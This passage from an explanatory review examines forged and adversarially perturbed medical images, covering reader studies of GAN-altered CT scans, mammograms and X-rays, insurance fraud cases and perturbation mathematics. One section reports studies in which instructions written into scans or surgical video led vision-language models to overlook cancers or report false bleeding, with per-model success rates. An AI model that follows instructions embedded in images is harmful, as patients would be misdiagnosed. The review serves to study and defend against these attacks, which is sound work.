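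The percentages in the second row would mean that the radiologists missed 85 of the 90 erased cancers and the model missed all 30, but the detailed table gives 81 and 26. The table also contradicts the introduction's statement that the model misdiagnosed every tampered patient. The table is the safer source because it lists every reader separately. However, the introduction's figures have been repeated more widely. *Data synthesis and adversarial networks* (2021), a review of cancer imaging, repeats its 60 and 87 per cent.

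Mirsky and colleagues also tested whether a forger needs a generative model. They pasted real tumours from other patients into ten healthy scans, mixed these with ten untouched scans of cancer patients, and asked one radiologist to sort them. The radiologist recognised all ten fakes but also called three of the untouched scans fake. In the forged scans, airways stopped abruptly and the grain of the picture changed at the edges of the pasted tissue. The radiologist knew that there were forgeries to find, and was the one who had spotted the pattern in the warned trial. The comparison therefore shows that crude forgeries are easier to catch for someone who is looking for them, but not whether an unwarned radiologist would have caught them.

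The team published its altered scans for others to study. It also added brain tumours to some MRI scans, but no radiologist judged those.

### Mammograms and a classifier that followed the forgery

For *A machine and human reader study on AI diagnosis model safety*, Zhou, Zuley and colleagues (2021) collected 4,346 mammograms from 1,284 women at the University of Pittsburgh. Biopsies had confirmed cancer in 366 of the women, and the other 918 had stayed free of it for at least a year. The researchers trained their own classifier to tell cancer from no cancer, using the images from 80 per cent of the women, and kept those from another 10 per cent for the final test.

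Zhou and colleagues tested a classifier on 74 mammograms with cancer and 364 without. For each one, a generative model produced a counterpart meant to show the opposite, with the cancer erased or a cancer inserted. At a threshold of 0.5, the classifier was right about 44 of the 74 original images with cancer and 319 of the 364 without. On the counterparts of those 363 images, it changed its answer for 42 of the 44 with erased cancers and 209 of the 319 with inserted ones, a total of 251 (69 per cent). When the test was repeated on smaller versions of the images, the classifier changed its answer on 240 of 346, also 69 per cent.

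Whether this counts as a failure of the classifier depends on what the altered images showed. Zhou and colleagues report that the classifier's AUC was 0.82 on the real images and 0.94 on the altered ones. They measured the second figure against flipped labels, so an image with an inserted cancer counted as positive and one with an erased cancer counted as negative.

Flipping all the labels turns an AUC of A into 1 − A, because every pair of images that the classifier had ranked correctly now counts as wrong. In the earlier example of ten lung scans, the number of correctly ranked pairs would fall from 21 of 24 to 3 of 24, and the AUC from 0.88 to 0.12. If the Pittsburgh classifier had given each altered image the same score as its original, its AUC against the flipped labels would have been 1 − 0.82, or 0.18. If the alterations had made its scores random, the AUC would have been near 0.5.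 The actual AUC was 0.94, which means the classifier ranked an image altered to show cancer above an image altered to show none in 94 of every 100 pairs.

That is what one would expect from software that reads the altered images according to what they show. The threshold results are also consistent with this, since the classifier flagged 66 per cent of the inserted cancers and 59 per cent of the real ones. On this interpretation, the figure of 251 out of 363 is closer to a measure of the classifier's accuracy than of its weakness. The other 112 would be images that the classifier misread or that were not altered successfully.

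The study by Zhou and colleagues cannot prove that its altered mammograms meet the definition of tampering, which depends on the reader's finding on the received image, R(x′). They recruited five breast specialists but asked them only whether each image was real, not what it showed, so R(x′) is unknown. They list the effect on radiologists' diagnoses as a question for later work.

A further reason for doubt is that the discriminator used to train the generator started as a copy of the classifier under test. The generator may therefore have learned to produce features that this classifier responds to strongly but a radiologist would not. To the extent that this happened, the result would be model fooling rather than tampering. The classifier's higher AUC on forged images than on real ones is consistent with this explanation, but also with forged cancers that were more typical than real ones.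 On the smaller images, the advantage disappeared (0.79 on forged images, against 0.82 on real ones).

### Which mammograms were real?

The five specialists had 14, 13, 12, seven and less than one year of experience in breast imaging. They first looked through 100 mammograms that they knew were real. Zhou and colleagues then had them judge another 100 without telling them that these were all real too. Three of the five judged only 53 to 60 per cent of these to be real. In the main test, the specialists judged 436 images, half of them altered. For training, they then studied 100 altered images, each beside its original and a third picture showing the difference between the two. Finally, they judged 440 new images, again half altered.

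| Reader (years of experience) | Altered images recognised, before → after training | Real images recognised, before → after | All images judged correctly, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (14) | 29% → 30% | 94% → 85% | 61% → 58% |
| 2 (13) | 51% → 65% | 65% → 49% | 58% → 57% |
| 3 (12) | 35% → 51% | 100% → 97% | 67% → 75% |
| 4 (7) | 71% → 70% | 94% → 95% | 82% → 82% |
| 5 (under 1) | 44% → 27% | 61% → 65% | 53% → 46% |

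Before training, the readers spotted between 29 and 71 per cent of the altered images. The best reader was the fourth most experienced, and the worst had 14 years of experience. The two readers who took by far the longest had the lowest overall scores.

Zhou and colleagues consider the training promising, but only Reader 3 clearly improved. Reader 2 recognised more of the altered images but fewer of the real ones, which suggests that she had become more suspicious of images in general rather than better at telling the two apart. Reader 5, the least experienced, got worse. Zhou and colleagues argue that hospitals can tolerate some false alarms because a second look at an image is a small burden. That may be true for Reader 3, who wrongly doubted 3 per cent of the real mammograms after training, but Reader 2 doubted half of them, and no clinic could investigate half of its mammograms.

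### What doctors saw in altered X-rays

In *Jekyll*, Mangaokar, Pu and colleagues (2021) altered chest X-rays of healthy people to show an enlarged heart. They asked three physicians, who did not know about the forgeries, to diagnose a mix of 50 altered X-rays, 50 real X-rays of enlarged hearts and 50 normal ones. At least two of the three saw the disease in 80 per cent of the altered X-rays and 88 per cent of the real cases, and all three saw it in 60 per cent of each. The difference between 80 and 88 per cent was not statistically significant, but with only 50 images in each group the study could easily have missed a modest difference. The physicians then tried to separate 50 fakes from 50 real images and were right 50.3 per cent of the time, about the same as guessing.

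Two features of the test made the forgeries more likely to pass as real. The physicians were residents (doctors still in specialist training) in internal and general medicine, who had experience with chest X-rays but were not radiologists. Mangaokar and colleagues also showed them only images to which a disease classifier had given a probability above 0.8, so the 80 per cent figure applies to the more convincing forgeries.

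Finlayson and colleagues pointed out that comparing a scan with the patient's earlier ones can reveal that it belongs to someone else. Mangaokar and colleagues aimed to change the disease while keeping the patient's other distinctive features. Unlike the lung and breast experiments, their study measured whether the altered images could still be matched to the patient. Matching software assigned about 95 per cent of the altered chest X-rays and 88 per cent of a set of altered retinal photographs to the right patient, so an identity check would pass most of these forgeries. A doctor might still wonder why the heart had grown since last year's X-ray, but Mangaokar and colleagues also produced series in which the heart enlarged by stages, and a doctor who examined several found them plausible.

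The earliest of the four studies, *Injecting and removing malignant features in mammography with CycleGAN* (Becker, Jendele and colleagues, 2018), was a pilot in which three radiologists rated how likely each mammogram was to show cancer and whether someone had modified it. The first round used 60 very small images (256 by 256 pixels), half of them altered. One radiologist's AUC for cancer fell from 0.85 on the originals to 0.63 on the altered images, a drop that just missed statistical significance. The other two did equally well on both sets. In the second round, which used somewhat larger images, all three radiologists' AUCs for cancer fell, from 0.77–0.84 to 0.59–0.69, but all three could now also pick out the altered images, with AUCs between 0.92 and 0.97.

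Becker and colleagues' Zurich pilot scored the radiologists against the patient's original diagnosis, whereas Zhou and colleagues' Pittsburgh study scored the classifier against the altered picture. A low score in Zurich and a high score in Pittsburgh therefore both indicate convincing alterations. In the Zurich pilot, perfectly convincing forgeries would have lowered a radiologist's AUC from 0.8 to about 0.2. The radiologists stayed above 0.5, so their answers still leaned towards the patient's true condition, and the alterations had obscured the evidence more than reversed it.

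Becker and colleagues concluded that forgeries are easier to spot in larger images because flaws show up in finer detail. Their second round does not isolate the effect of size, because by then the radiologists knew the first results and roughly which flaws to expect. The Pittsburgh images had nearly 12 times as many pixels as the larger Zurich ones, yet the specialists in the Pittsburgh study recognised fewer of the fakes. Two of them also judged smaller versions of the Pittsburgh images, and size affected them in opposite ways. Reader 1 recognised 61 per cent of the small fakes and 29 per cent of the large ones, while Reader 2 recognised 31 per cent of the small and 51 per cent of the large. The quality of the generative model probably matters more than image size.

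### The word "adversarial"

Three of the four papers describe their work as adversarial. Mirsky and colleagues call CT-GAN "an effective adversarial machine learning attack" because the screening model accepted the forgeries. Becker and colleagues put "adversarial attack" in their title, and Zhou and colleagues call every altered mammogram an adversarial sample.

The word "adversarial" can be confusing because researchers use it in several ways. A generative adversarial network is named for the contest between its two halves, which need not involve an attacker. In research on classifiers, an adversarial example usually means an input with a small, calculated change, called an adversarial perturbation, that fools the model. The cancers inserted into the lung scans were tampering, not adversarial perturbations, because radiologists saw and reported them, so R(x′) ≠ R(x). The Pittsburgh mammograms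 probably belong in the same class, though nobody asked a radiologist to diagnose them.

A developer who takes the published success rate of 69 per cent for a defect might train the classifier to keep its original answer on the altered mammograms, which would teach it to disregard things that look like cancer. The rate is also not comparable with the success rate of an invisible perturbation, because the two do not measure the same weakness.

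Mangaokar and colleagues use "adversarial samples" only for changes that people cannot see. They altered the visible anatomy because a radiologist would notice that a perturbed X-ray still looks healthy. Zhou and colleagues changed the content of the mammograms for nearly the same reason. Both teams describe the difference between model fooling and tampering, although Zhou and colleagues use a single word for both.

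### How far the results reach

Fourteen people, eleven of them radiologists, judged images in the four studies. Counting readings instead of readers makes the evidence look larger than it is. The 90 readings of inserted lung cancers came from three radiologists who looked at the same 30 scans. A group that small can easily leave out radiologists who are better at noticing forgeries, if they exist. If three in ten radiologists could recognise such images as fake, a randomly chosen group of three would include none of them about a third of the time (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 ≈ 0.34).

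Mirsky and colleagues defend using only three radiologists by noting that medical studies often use three readers. Agreement among the three and the model was 0.84, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement, and they infer that more radiologists would probably not have changed the outcome. High agreement does make it unlikely that one unusual reader drove the result. It is weaker evidence about radiologists unlike these three, such as chest specialists with 20 years of practice. In Pittsburgh, five people with the same specialty spotted between 29 and 71 per cent of fakes, so a group of three drawn from them could have done well or badly depending on who was chosen.

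The lung experiment used complete scans, but both mammogram studies shrank their images. The larger of the two Pittsburgh sizes kept between 18 and 29 per cent of the original pixels, depending on the original format, and Becker and colleagues put clinical mammograms at about a hundred times the size of theirs. Radiologists look for tiny specks of calcium and fine distortions of tissue in mammograms, and shrinking an image can remove these along with the flaws that reveal a forgery. In the all-real session, three Pittsburgh specialists judged at least four in ten genuine mammograms to be fake, perhaps because the reduced versions did not look like the ones they read at work. The mammogram studies do not show how well radiologists would detect the same forgeries at full size on a hospital monitor.

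None of the four teams reports giving its readers earlier scans, symptoms or test results. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that radiologists normally have this information and that it can alert them to a substituted image. It would help most when an erased cancer was visible on an earlier scan or an inserted one appeared to have grown impossibly fast, and less with a patient's first screening scan. Cancer also appeared in half of the lung scans, counting altered and untouched ones together, which is far more often than in a screening programme. A reader who has just seen several cancers in a row may accept the next one more readily.

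Other limits suggest that these studies understate how hard fakes are to spot in practice. The researchers asked some readers to look for fakes, which made the task easier. The generative models also date from 2018 to 2021, and newer ones make better pictures. The Radiological Society of North America's *Deepfake X-Rays Fool Radiologists and AI*, a report on a 2026 study, describes radiologists struggling to recognise X-rays generated entirely by AI.

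The best-supported result is that radiologists who have not been warned of tampering accept well-made forgeries in lung CT scans. Jekyll's test with residents gives weaker evidence of the same for chest X-rays. For mammograms, there is good evidence that specialists overlook many altered images, but little about what they would diagnose from them.

### Misuse outside the laboratory

As of December 2026, there appears to be no publicly documented case of someone changing a diagnosis or an insurance payment by using a generative model to add disease to a patient's scan or remove it. Mirsky and colleagues intercepted and altered scans in a working hospital's network, but that was a penetration test, a staged break-in to find weaknesses. The frauds that courts, insurers and regulators have described involve real X-rays under false names, or forged paperwork.

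In the clearest court case, from Ohio, the head of a company that took X-rays in nursing homes billed public insurers for thousands of services that his company never provided, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *President of Radiology Services Company Sentenced to 15 Years in Prison* (2022). About 151 of the services were dated after the patient's death. When one insurer audited him, he forged orders and reports and supplied false X-ray images. Investigators found that he had used the same picture as different images of one patient and as images of different patients. He received about $2 million. As far as the account shows, nobody had edited the anatomy in the pictures, but presenting one person's X-ray as another's is tampering under the definition whenever the two would support different findings.

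De Sarkar (2025), in *2 Talegaon doctors arrested for Rs 22 Lakh insurance scam*, reports that police near Pune, India, arrested two doctors whom an insurer suspected of filing false claims worth 2.2 million rupees for at least 14 patients. The insurer's auditors had noticed identical test results, including X-ray images, in different patients' files. The article does not report a conviction.

In the recorded cases that involve AI, people have mostly used it to produce documents. The most detailed are from South Korea. In December 2025, a Busan court sentenced a man in his twenties to two years in prison for claiming about 150 million won with medical certificates he had made with ChatGPT, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Created Medical Certificates with ChatGPT and Demanded Insurance Payouts*. The Korea Times' *Sophisticated AI-powered insurance fraud tests detection systems* (2026)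 describes a woman who filed 39 claims in three years, for conditions from broken fingers to cancer. Her insurer compared the papers with hospital records and found that she had used AI to fabricate the layouts, seals and doctors' signatures. The newspaper says there are no separate statistics on AI forgery, but the industry considers it a major reason for the record 1.16 trillion won of insurance fraud detected the year before. In June 2026, Herald Business reported that South Korea's Financial Services Commission had formed a task force on AI insurance fraud, after reports that insurers could not recognise forged medical documents.

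Reports from other countries are similar. In the United States, Recamara (2026), in *AI is making health insurance fraud faster, cheaper and harder to detect*, cites federal charges against two marketing executives over AI-made recordings in which elderly patients seemed to agree to receive products. The recordings allegedly supported about $703 million in false claims. For Britain, the OECD's *AI-Generated Evidence Fuels Record Insurance Fraud at Aviva* (2026), an entry in a public log of AI incidents, mentions AI-made accident scenes and documents but no medical scans. Another entry in the log, *Man Uses AI to Forge Medical Documents for Restaurant Extortion in Shanghai* (2026), describes the case closest to a tampered scan. A man forged medical documents and images to support false claims of food poisoning, and obtained 2,500 yuan from two restaurants before the police arrested him. The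 entry does not describe the images.

In a 1999 study in the *Journal of the American Dental Association*, described by Dentistry Today, researchers added decay, fractures, large fillings and diseased roots to dental X-rays and sent them to insurance companies for approval of treatment. The companies authorised the treatment in every case. Their staff did not know they were part of a test, which makes this the only one of these experiments that took place under working conditions. It also shows that this kind of dental fraud was feasible without a generative model, two decades before CT-GAN. Díaz-Flores-García (2017) reports that dentists also mostly failed to recognise altered X-rays.

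No known case of tampering involves a generative model, which is some evidence that such tampering is rare. Forging a certificate requires no access to a hospital's files, and submitting someone else's X-ray requires no skill, so a fraudster has little reason to attempt anything harder. Gilmer and colleagues likewise argued that attackers have easier options than perturbations.

But successful tampering might go unrecorded. If a repeat scan shows no tumour, the doctor will probably suspect an ordinary false alarm, and a cancer that turns up a year after a clear scan looks like one the radiologist missed. The frauds in Ohio and Pune left the same image in several patients' records, which an auditor can find by comparing files, but altering a patient's own scan would leave no such duplicate.

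## Studies that misled the diagnostic model

The software that reported Mirsky and colleagues' inserted lung tumours was correct about what the images showed. Other researchers have left the finding in the image alone and changed only the software's output. *Adversarial attacks on medical machine learning* (Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues, *Science*, 2019) shows a photograph of a harmless mole that a classifier rated benign with more than 99 per cent confidence. After the researchers changed the pixels by amounts too small to see, the classifier rated the same mole malignant with 100 per cent confidence. The change, called an adversarial perturbation, looks like random noise, but a computer calculated it to mislead that classifier.

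### How tiny changes add up

Let x be the authentic image, written as a long list of pixel values, and let δ (delta) be a list of changes, one for each pixel. An adversarial perturbation is a δ for which

x′ = x + δ, ‖δ‖ ≤ ε, and f(x′) ≠ f(x).

Here ‖δ‖ is the size of the change, often measured as the largest change to any single pixel, and ε (epsilon) is a limit that researchers choose. They usually assume that a change below this limit would not alter the reader's finding, so R(x′) = R(x). The assumption is reasonable for an 18-millimetre nodule, which nobody could draw without changing some pixels a lot. It is less safe for a faint haze in the lung, which differs only slightly from healthy tissue and might fit under a loose limit.

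Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, explained the effect of such small changes with arithmetic. The most basic classifier multiplies each pixel value by a weight and sums the results to get a score. Suppose an image has a million pixels with values between 0 and 1, and each weight is either 0.001 or −0.001. Shifting every pixel by 0.001, upwards where its weight is positive and downwards where it is negative, adds 0.001 × 0.001, or one millionth, to the score per pixel. Together, the million pixels add 1.

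The shift is about four of the 4,096 shades in a 12-bit image, too small for anyone to see. But if the classifier converts scores to probabilities with the usual S-shaped (logistic) curve, raising the score from −0.5 to 0.5 raises the probability of cancer from 38 to 62 per cent. A hospital that flags scans above 50 per cent would flag this one.

Random shifts of the same size barely change the score, because about half of them raise it and half lower it. Just as the numbers of heads and tails in a million coin tosses typically differ by about a thousand, all but about a thousand of the million shifts cancel out. The score moves by about 0.001, and the probability of cancer stays at 38 per cent.

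In general, if an image has n pixels, the weights have an average size of m and each pixel shifts by ε, then shifts that all match the signs of their weights move the score by εmn. Random shifts move it by about εm√n. Calculated shifts therefore move the score about √n times as far as random ones, a factor that is 1,000 in the example and grows with the size of the image.

Goodfellow and colleagues altered images of handwritten digits to mislead a simple classifier that distinguished 3s from 7s. Its error rate rose from 1.6 to 99 per cent, although people could still read the digits easily.

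Bortsova, González-Gonzalo and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Attack Vulnerability of Medical Image Analysis Systems*, made a similar comparison with medical images. They calculated perturbations for three kinds of image, then shuffled each perturbation by moving its values to random pixels. The shuffled version contains the same values but no longer matches the weights. The table shows the classifiers' AUCs at the perturbation strength the team used in its later experiments. The ranges cover two ways of calculating the perturbation.

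| Images | Untouched | Calculated perturbation | Same perturbation, shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retinal photographs | 0.86 | 0.44–0.56 | 0.85 |
| Chest X-rays | 0.75 | 0.55–0.57 | 0.75 |
| Lymph node tissue | 0.87 | 0.56 | 0.87 |

The shuffled noise barely affected the classifiers, as expected from the sum. An accidental disturbance of equal size, such as ordinary scanner noise, would be very unlikely to have the same effect as a calculated one.

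The sum is exact for a classifier that only multiplies and adds, but modern neural networks also use non-linear operations. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that networks still behave almost linearly near any given image, but measurements in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) contradict this. The networks in that study were clearly non-linear even within a small distance of an image, and more so in the direction of a perturbation than in a random direction.

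A newer explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has dimensions, so the concepts overlap and changing one also changes others. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, propose it as a major cause, perhaps the main one, and found that changing the amount of superposition in small test networks changed how easily perturbations fooled them. They also note that researchers have not agreed on the basic mechanism. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) reports that superposition is enough to make a network vulnerable but is not required. The way many small changes add up therefore explains why perturbations can work, but not everything about how they work in deep networks.

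### Three classifiers that got everything wrong

The mole came from experiments that Finlayson and colleagues first described in a 2018 preprint, which also predicted fraud against insurers' software. They built three classifiers modelled on the best published systems of the time. One detected diabetic eye disease in retinal photographs, one a collapsed lung on chest X-rays, and one melanoma in close-up photographs of the skin. They then perturbed the test images under two assumptions about the attacker's access. The white-box attacker had the classifier itself, while the black-box attacker had only a similar one and calculated the perturbation on that, hoping it would also fool the target.

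| Task | Accuracy on untouched images | White-box attack | Black-box attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetic eye disease | 91.0% | 0% | 0.01% |
| Collapsed lung | 94.9% | 0% | 15.1% |
| Melanoma | 87.6% | 0% | 37.9% |

In the white-box tests, the perturbations made the classifiers rank every diseased image below every healthy one, giving an AUC of 0.000 for all three tasks. The classifiers' average confidence in their wrong answers was 100 per cent, so a doctor could not have used low confidence as a warning.

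Finlayson and colleagues scored the answers against the original diagnoses, which is the right standard as long as the altered images still show what the originals showed.

They also pasted a calculated patch, plainly visible, over part of each picture. Accuracy fell below 1 per cent in the white-box tests and below 10 per cent in the black-box tests. Patches made from ordinary pictures of the opposite diagnosis left accuracy between 67.5 and 92.1 per cent. Because one patch works on any image, Finlayson and colleagues point out that somebody could attach it to the camera. The file would then be unaltered after capture, and a later check for changes would find none. But anyone who looked at the picture would see the patch, so the attack makes sense only where no person looks at the pictures. If the patch covered the diseased area, a reader could also no longer report the same finding.

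The black-box results depend heavily on how closely the attacker's model resembles the target. Finlayson and colleagues gave both models the same design and started both from a network pretrained on a large public collection of everyday photographs. Bortsova and colleagues varied these conditions. Their retinal classifier, also pretrained, had an AUC of 0.94 on untouched images. Attacks reduced this to 0.00 when the attacker's model had the same design and pretraining, and to 0.24 when it had a different design but the same pretraining. When the attacker's model was not pretrained, the AUC fell only to between 0.80 and 0.86. In most comparisons, attacks were also weaker when the attacker's model had been trained on different patients' images.

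Bortsova and colleagues note that earlier black-box studies in medicine had always given the attacker the same training data as the target. An outsider would not have the training data for software that a company trained on private hospital images, so the figures in the table above probably overstate what an outsider could achieve against it. They are more accurate for software built from public parts.

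Ma, Niu and colleagues (2019) found in *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Based Medical Image Analysis Systems* that medical classifiers can be more vulnerable to these attacks than classifiers of everyday photographs, but that simple detectors easily recognised the perturbed medical images.

### Who would want to fool the software

The 2018 preprint and the *Science* article are best known for their argument about money. Finlayson and colleagues put medical fraud in the United States at $250 billion a year. Much of it is upcoding, or billing for a more expensive service than the doctor provided. Insurers use software to catch this, and doctors already adjust what they submit with the software in mind. The *Science* article cites advice on a professional society's website not to enter the code for metabolic syndrome for patients with obesity, because insurers were likely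 to refuse the combination. The society recommended billing instead for the conditions that make up the syndrome, such as high blood pressure, so the codes would still be accurate.

Finlayson and colleagues expected the same contest to spread to images once insurers required software to confirm a diagnosis. In the *Science* article's example, a dermatologist perturbs photographs of harmless moles so that a classifier labels them melanomas and the insurer pays for their removal. As an example of someone with the motive, the preprint mentions a Florida dermatologist who was sentenced to 22 years in prison after performing more than 3,000 unnecessary procedures.

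Drug companies and insurers, like doctors, could have a motive to fool a diagnostic model. A drug company could perturb the scans that patients have after treatment, if a regulator let software measure the tumours. An insurer that had to pay for eye surgery whenever software confirmed the disease could perturb the images of mild cases to avoid paying. In 2019 Finlayson and colleagues knew of no such attack in health care, and the Ohio, Pune and South Korean frauds did not involve one either.

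*Workarounds and Medical Machine Learning* (Slee, 2019) objects that the *Science* article treats doctors as attackers when many of them are correcting bad decisions. Slee defines a workaround as an input deliberately shaped to make a system correct a mistake. The essay cites a study of welfare caseworkers in Ontario who learned to enter their clients' details so that an automated system's decisions came closer to their own reading of the clients' needs and the law.

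In a workaround, the software is wrong about the authentic image, f(x) ≠ R(x), and the change makes it right, f(x′) = R(x). In an attack, the software starts out right and the change makes it wrong. Slee's main point is that nobody can tell the two apart when the correct answer is unknown. If dermatologists disagree about a mole, a perturbation that turns "benign" into "malignant" might be fraud or might get a patient the operation they need. The *Science* article concedes part of this with a hypothetical doctor who is certain that a patient needs a strong painkiller and words the record so that the insurer's risk software approves it.

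Finlayson and colleagues had suggested storing a digital fingerprint of each image when it was captured, so that investigators could later see whether anyone had changed it. Slee replied that this would stop workarounds along with attacks and would reduce doctors' room for judgement. Slee also thought their article gave too little attention to what insurers might do to the system, such as routinely refusing claims because many patients and doctors lack the time to appeal.

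The objection is strong for billing codes and written notes, where doctors must choose among several honest options, but weaker for images. A doctor who retakes a blurred photograph gives the software better information about the patient. Adding calculated noise gives it none, because the noise would produce the same answer whether or not the patient was ill. A doctor who thinks the software is wrong about a picture can say so openly, and an insurer that ignores such appeals needs better rules. Slee's argument does show that proving a file was altered does not settle whether the final answer was false.

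Another objection is that someone who can add a perturbation to a file could usually draw a tumour into it instead and deceive the radiologist as well as the model, which is why Mangaokar and colleagues altered the visible anatomy. In 2020, Bortsova and colleagues thought perturbations were the more likely threat, because forged anatomy was difficult to make and might look wrong, while a small perturbation is bound to look realistic. Their argument is somewhat weaker now, since the radiologists in the CT-GAN study accepted nearly all of the inserted tumours as real and generative models have improved since then.

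Fooling the model still suits some attackers better, such as one who can reach only the software's copy of the image. A hospital may send images to an outside company's model while the radiologist reads the hospital's own copy. Changes to the outside copy cannot deceive the radiologist, who does not see them, so they need not be invisible.

Another is a provider who wants a fraudulent payment but also wants the medical record to stay accurate. A dermatologist who bills for removing harmless moles doesn't want the next doctor to find a melanoma in the patient's file and order scans or chemotherapy. If the dermatologist perturbs the photograph, the file stays accurate for anyone who reads it.

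An attacker may also expect somebody to look at the image later. Gilmer and colleagues accepted that a less noticeable change could give better deniability and go undetected for longer. An auditor who sees a harmless mole and the answer "malignant" will probably blame the software, which does make mistakes. If the authentic image survives, the auditor can rule out an ordinary mistake by running the software on both copies and comparing the answers.

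### Instructions written into the image

Prompt injection is a way to fool a vision-language model without any calculation. The model can read words in an image and may follow an instruction written there as though the user had typed it.

Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues (2025) tested prompt injection in *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology*. They used images from 18 patients with confirmed cancers, three each from CT, MRI, ultrasound, endoscopy, skin photography and tissue slides. They asked four models to describe the images, with and without an added instruction to overlook the disease, and counted how often each model missed the cancer. They report 594 attacks in total.

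| Model | Cancers missed without the instruction | Cancers missed with it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 35% | 70% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17% | 57% |
| GPT-4o | 22% | 89% |
| Reka Core | 41% | 92% |

The models missed many cancers even without an attack, so the second column alone would exaggerate the attack's effect. Clusmann and colleagues therefore define the success rate as the difference between the two columns, which is 67 points for GPT-4o and 40 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

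Some of these attacks left the patient's scan unchanged (x′ = x) and put the instructions in the typed request or in a separate image that the model received just before the scan. A signature on the scan would not help against them, and the definition of model fooling covers them only if x stands for everything the model receives.

The team wrote some of the instructions in legible type and others in type too faint or too small to notice easily. This made little difference for GPT-4o and Reka Core. Claude 3 Opus missed 69 per cent of cancers when the text was legible but only 14 per cent when it was faint, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet missed 58 and 33 per cent respectively. The team also tried two remedies, reminding the model to behave ethically and having a second model check its answer. Both failed for three of the models, but the reminder cut successful attacks on Claude 3.5 Sonnet from about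 65 to 28 per cent.

In *Adversarial vulnerability assessment of vision language models for healthcare*, Shiroshima and Takemoto (2025) repeated the design with newer models and added perturbations. They also used 18 confirmed cancers, three from each of the same six image types. MedGemma is Google's medical model, which anyone can download. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded.

| Model | Embedded instructions | Perturbations calculated on other models |
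|---|---|---|
| MedGemma | 38% | 37% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 48% | 6% |
| GPT-5 | 57% | 44% |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 69% | 17% |

The models rank differently in the two columns. Claude 4.1 Opus was the most likely to follow an embedded instruction but resisted perturbations fairly well, so a hospital cannot infer resistance to one attack from resistance to the other. Perturbations calculated on MedGemma itself succeeded more than 80 per cent of the time, compared with 37 per cent for those calculated on other models. An attacker can calculate perturbations on any model that is free to download, but not on one that its maker runs on its own servers.

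Shiroshima and Takemoto suggest that medical training makes a model more resistant to embedded instructions. Their evidence is thin, because they tested only one medical model. They also used 18 cases, so each image counts for more than 5 percentage points, and the gap between MedGemma and Claude 4 Sonnet is about two images. The results do suggest that a year of progress had not solved the problem, because GPT-5's 57 per cent is not far below the 67 points that Clusmann and colleagues measured for GPT-4o, though the two teams may not have used the same instructions.

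Zhang, Qadir and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt injection attacks on vision-language models for surgical decision support*, tested video rather than still images. They showed four models 100 short clips of operations and set them eight tasks, such as spotting bleeding or a forgotten sponge. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best of the four, was right 80 per cent of the time. With misleading text on screen throughout the clip, its accuracy fell to 50 per cent, and that of the other three fell from 65–74 per cent to 16–24 per cent. Text that appeared only briefly reduced accuracy less.

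False text made the models miss bleeding in clips that showed it and report bleeding in clips that didn't. Qwen 2.5-VL correctly classified 70 per cent of the clips without bleeding, but only 3 per cent once the text claimed there was bleeding. Zhang and colleagues also disguised the text as part of the equipment's normal display. The disguised text was usually less effective than the obvious version, but it misled GPT-o4-mini just as often.

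When Zhang and colleagues asked the models to judge the colour, flow, source and amount of blood before giving a verdict, the wrong verdicts came after wrong intermediate answers. They conclude that the false text disrupts the model's perception and does not merely override its final answer. But a model that had already accepted the false text could also produce intermediate answers to match. Answering in steps raised Qwen's accuracy under attack from 42 to 67 per cent but lowered GPT-o4-mini's from 50 to 37.

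The largest recent study of perturbations is *When Background Matters* (2026), in which Ghosh, Baidya and colleagues altered 1,000 medical images and tested six vision-language models. They changed only the background, outside the area that mattered for the diagnosis, and had no access to the models they attacked. In one example, a model described a possible tumour on a brain MRI but called the altered scan normal.

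A language model graded how far each answer had moved toward a wrong but believable diagnosis, on a scale from 0 to 1. The three most easily misled models scored between 0.68 and 0.79, and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored a little under 0.5. These grades are not shares of patients misdiagnosed, so they are not directly comparable with the percentages from the other studies. In the results table from Ghosh and colleagues, their method scores 0.41 on GPT-5 and an earlier method scores 0.33. That is a gain of at most a quarter, although they state that their method nearly doubled the best earlier result.

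### Did clinicians still see the same finding?

Each of these studies counts as model fooling only if the visible finding stayed the same. The table shows what each team did to establish that.

| Study | Who judged the altered images | What they judged |
|---|---|---|
| Finlayson and colleagues (preprint) | the researchers | whether they could see the change |
| Bortsova and colleagues | the lead researchers, on a sample | how noticeable the change was beside the original |
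| Clusmann and colleagues | no reader test reported | physicians confirmed the original diagnoses, and one scored the models' answers |
| Shiroshima and Takemoto | no reader test reported | |
| Zhang and colleagues | no reader test among the results | |
| Ghosh and colleagues | three medical interns, supervised by a senior expert | image quality and the effect on the model's answer |

Mirsky and colleagues asked clinicians who did not know about the changes to diagnose the altered lung scans. None of the six teams reports doing this with its own images, so the evidence that the finding stayed the same is indirect and varies in strength.

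Bortsova and colleagues could hardly see the perturbation in retinal photographs and tissue slides. At the same strength they could see it in chest X-rays, though they called it subtle. A radiologist might dismiss it as a grainy exposure or mistake it for a faint shadow in the lung, and the researchers' own impression is not enough to tell which. A radiologist who reported a shadow would be describing a different finding, so the attack would have accidentally become tampering.

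Ghosh and colleagues came closest to a clinical check. The interns gave the altered images an average of 3.5 for preserved quality, compared with 3.1 and 1.5 for images altered by two earlier methods. But a quality rating doesn't show whether the rater would still reach the same diagnosis. Restricting the changes to the background makes them less likely to create a new finding, although software chose which area counted as background. If a chest X-ray shows a mass in the middle and a broken rib at the edge, software that marks only the mass would leave the rib open to change.

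A few words embedded beside a tumour do not alter the tumour, so the main question is whether anyone would notice them. Clusmann and colleagues describe their faint and tiny instructions as not obvious to human observers but report no test of this. Legible text would still count as model fooling, because the radiologist's finding would not change, but it would reveal the attack to anyone who read it.

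## Signatures, watermarks and records of origin

Clinicians are needed to show that an altered image still supports the same finding, and most of the model-fooling studies did not involve any. Detecting that a file has changed takes only arithmetic, provided that somebody recorded what the file contained when the scanner made it. A digital signature is such a record. Software companies also use digital signatures to protect their updates.

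### Hash, sign, store, verify

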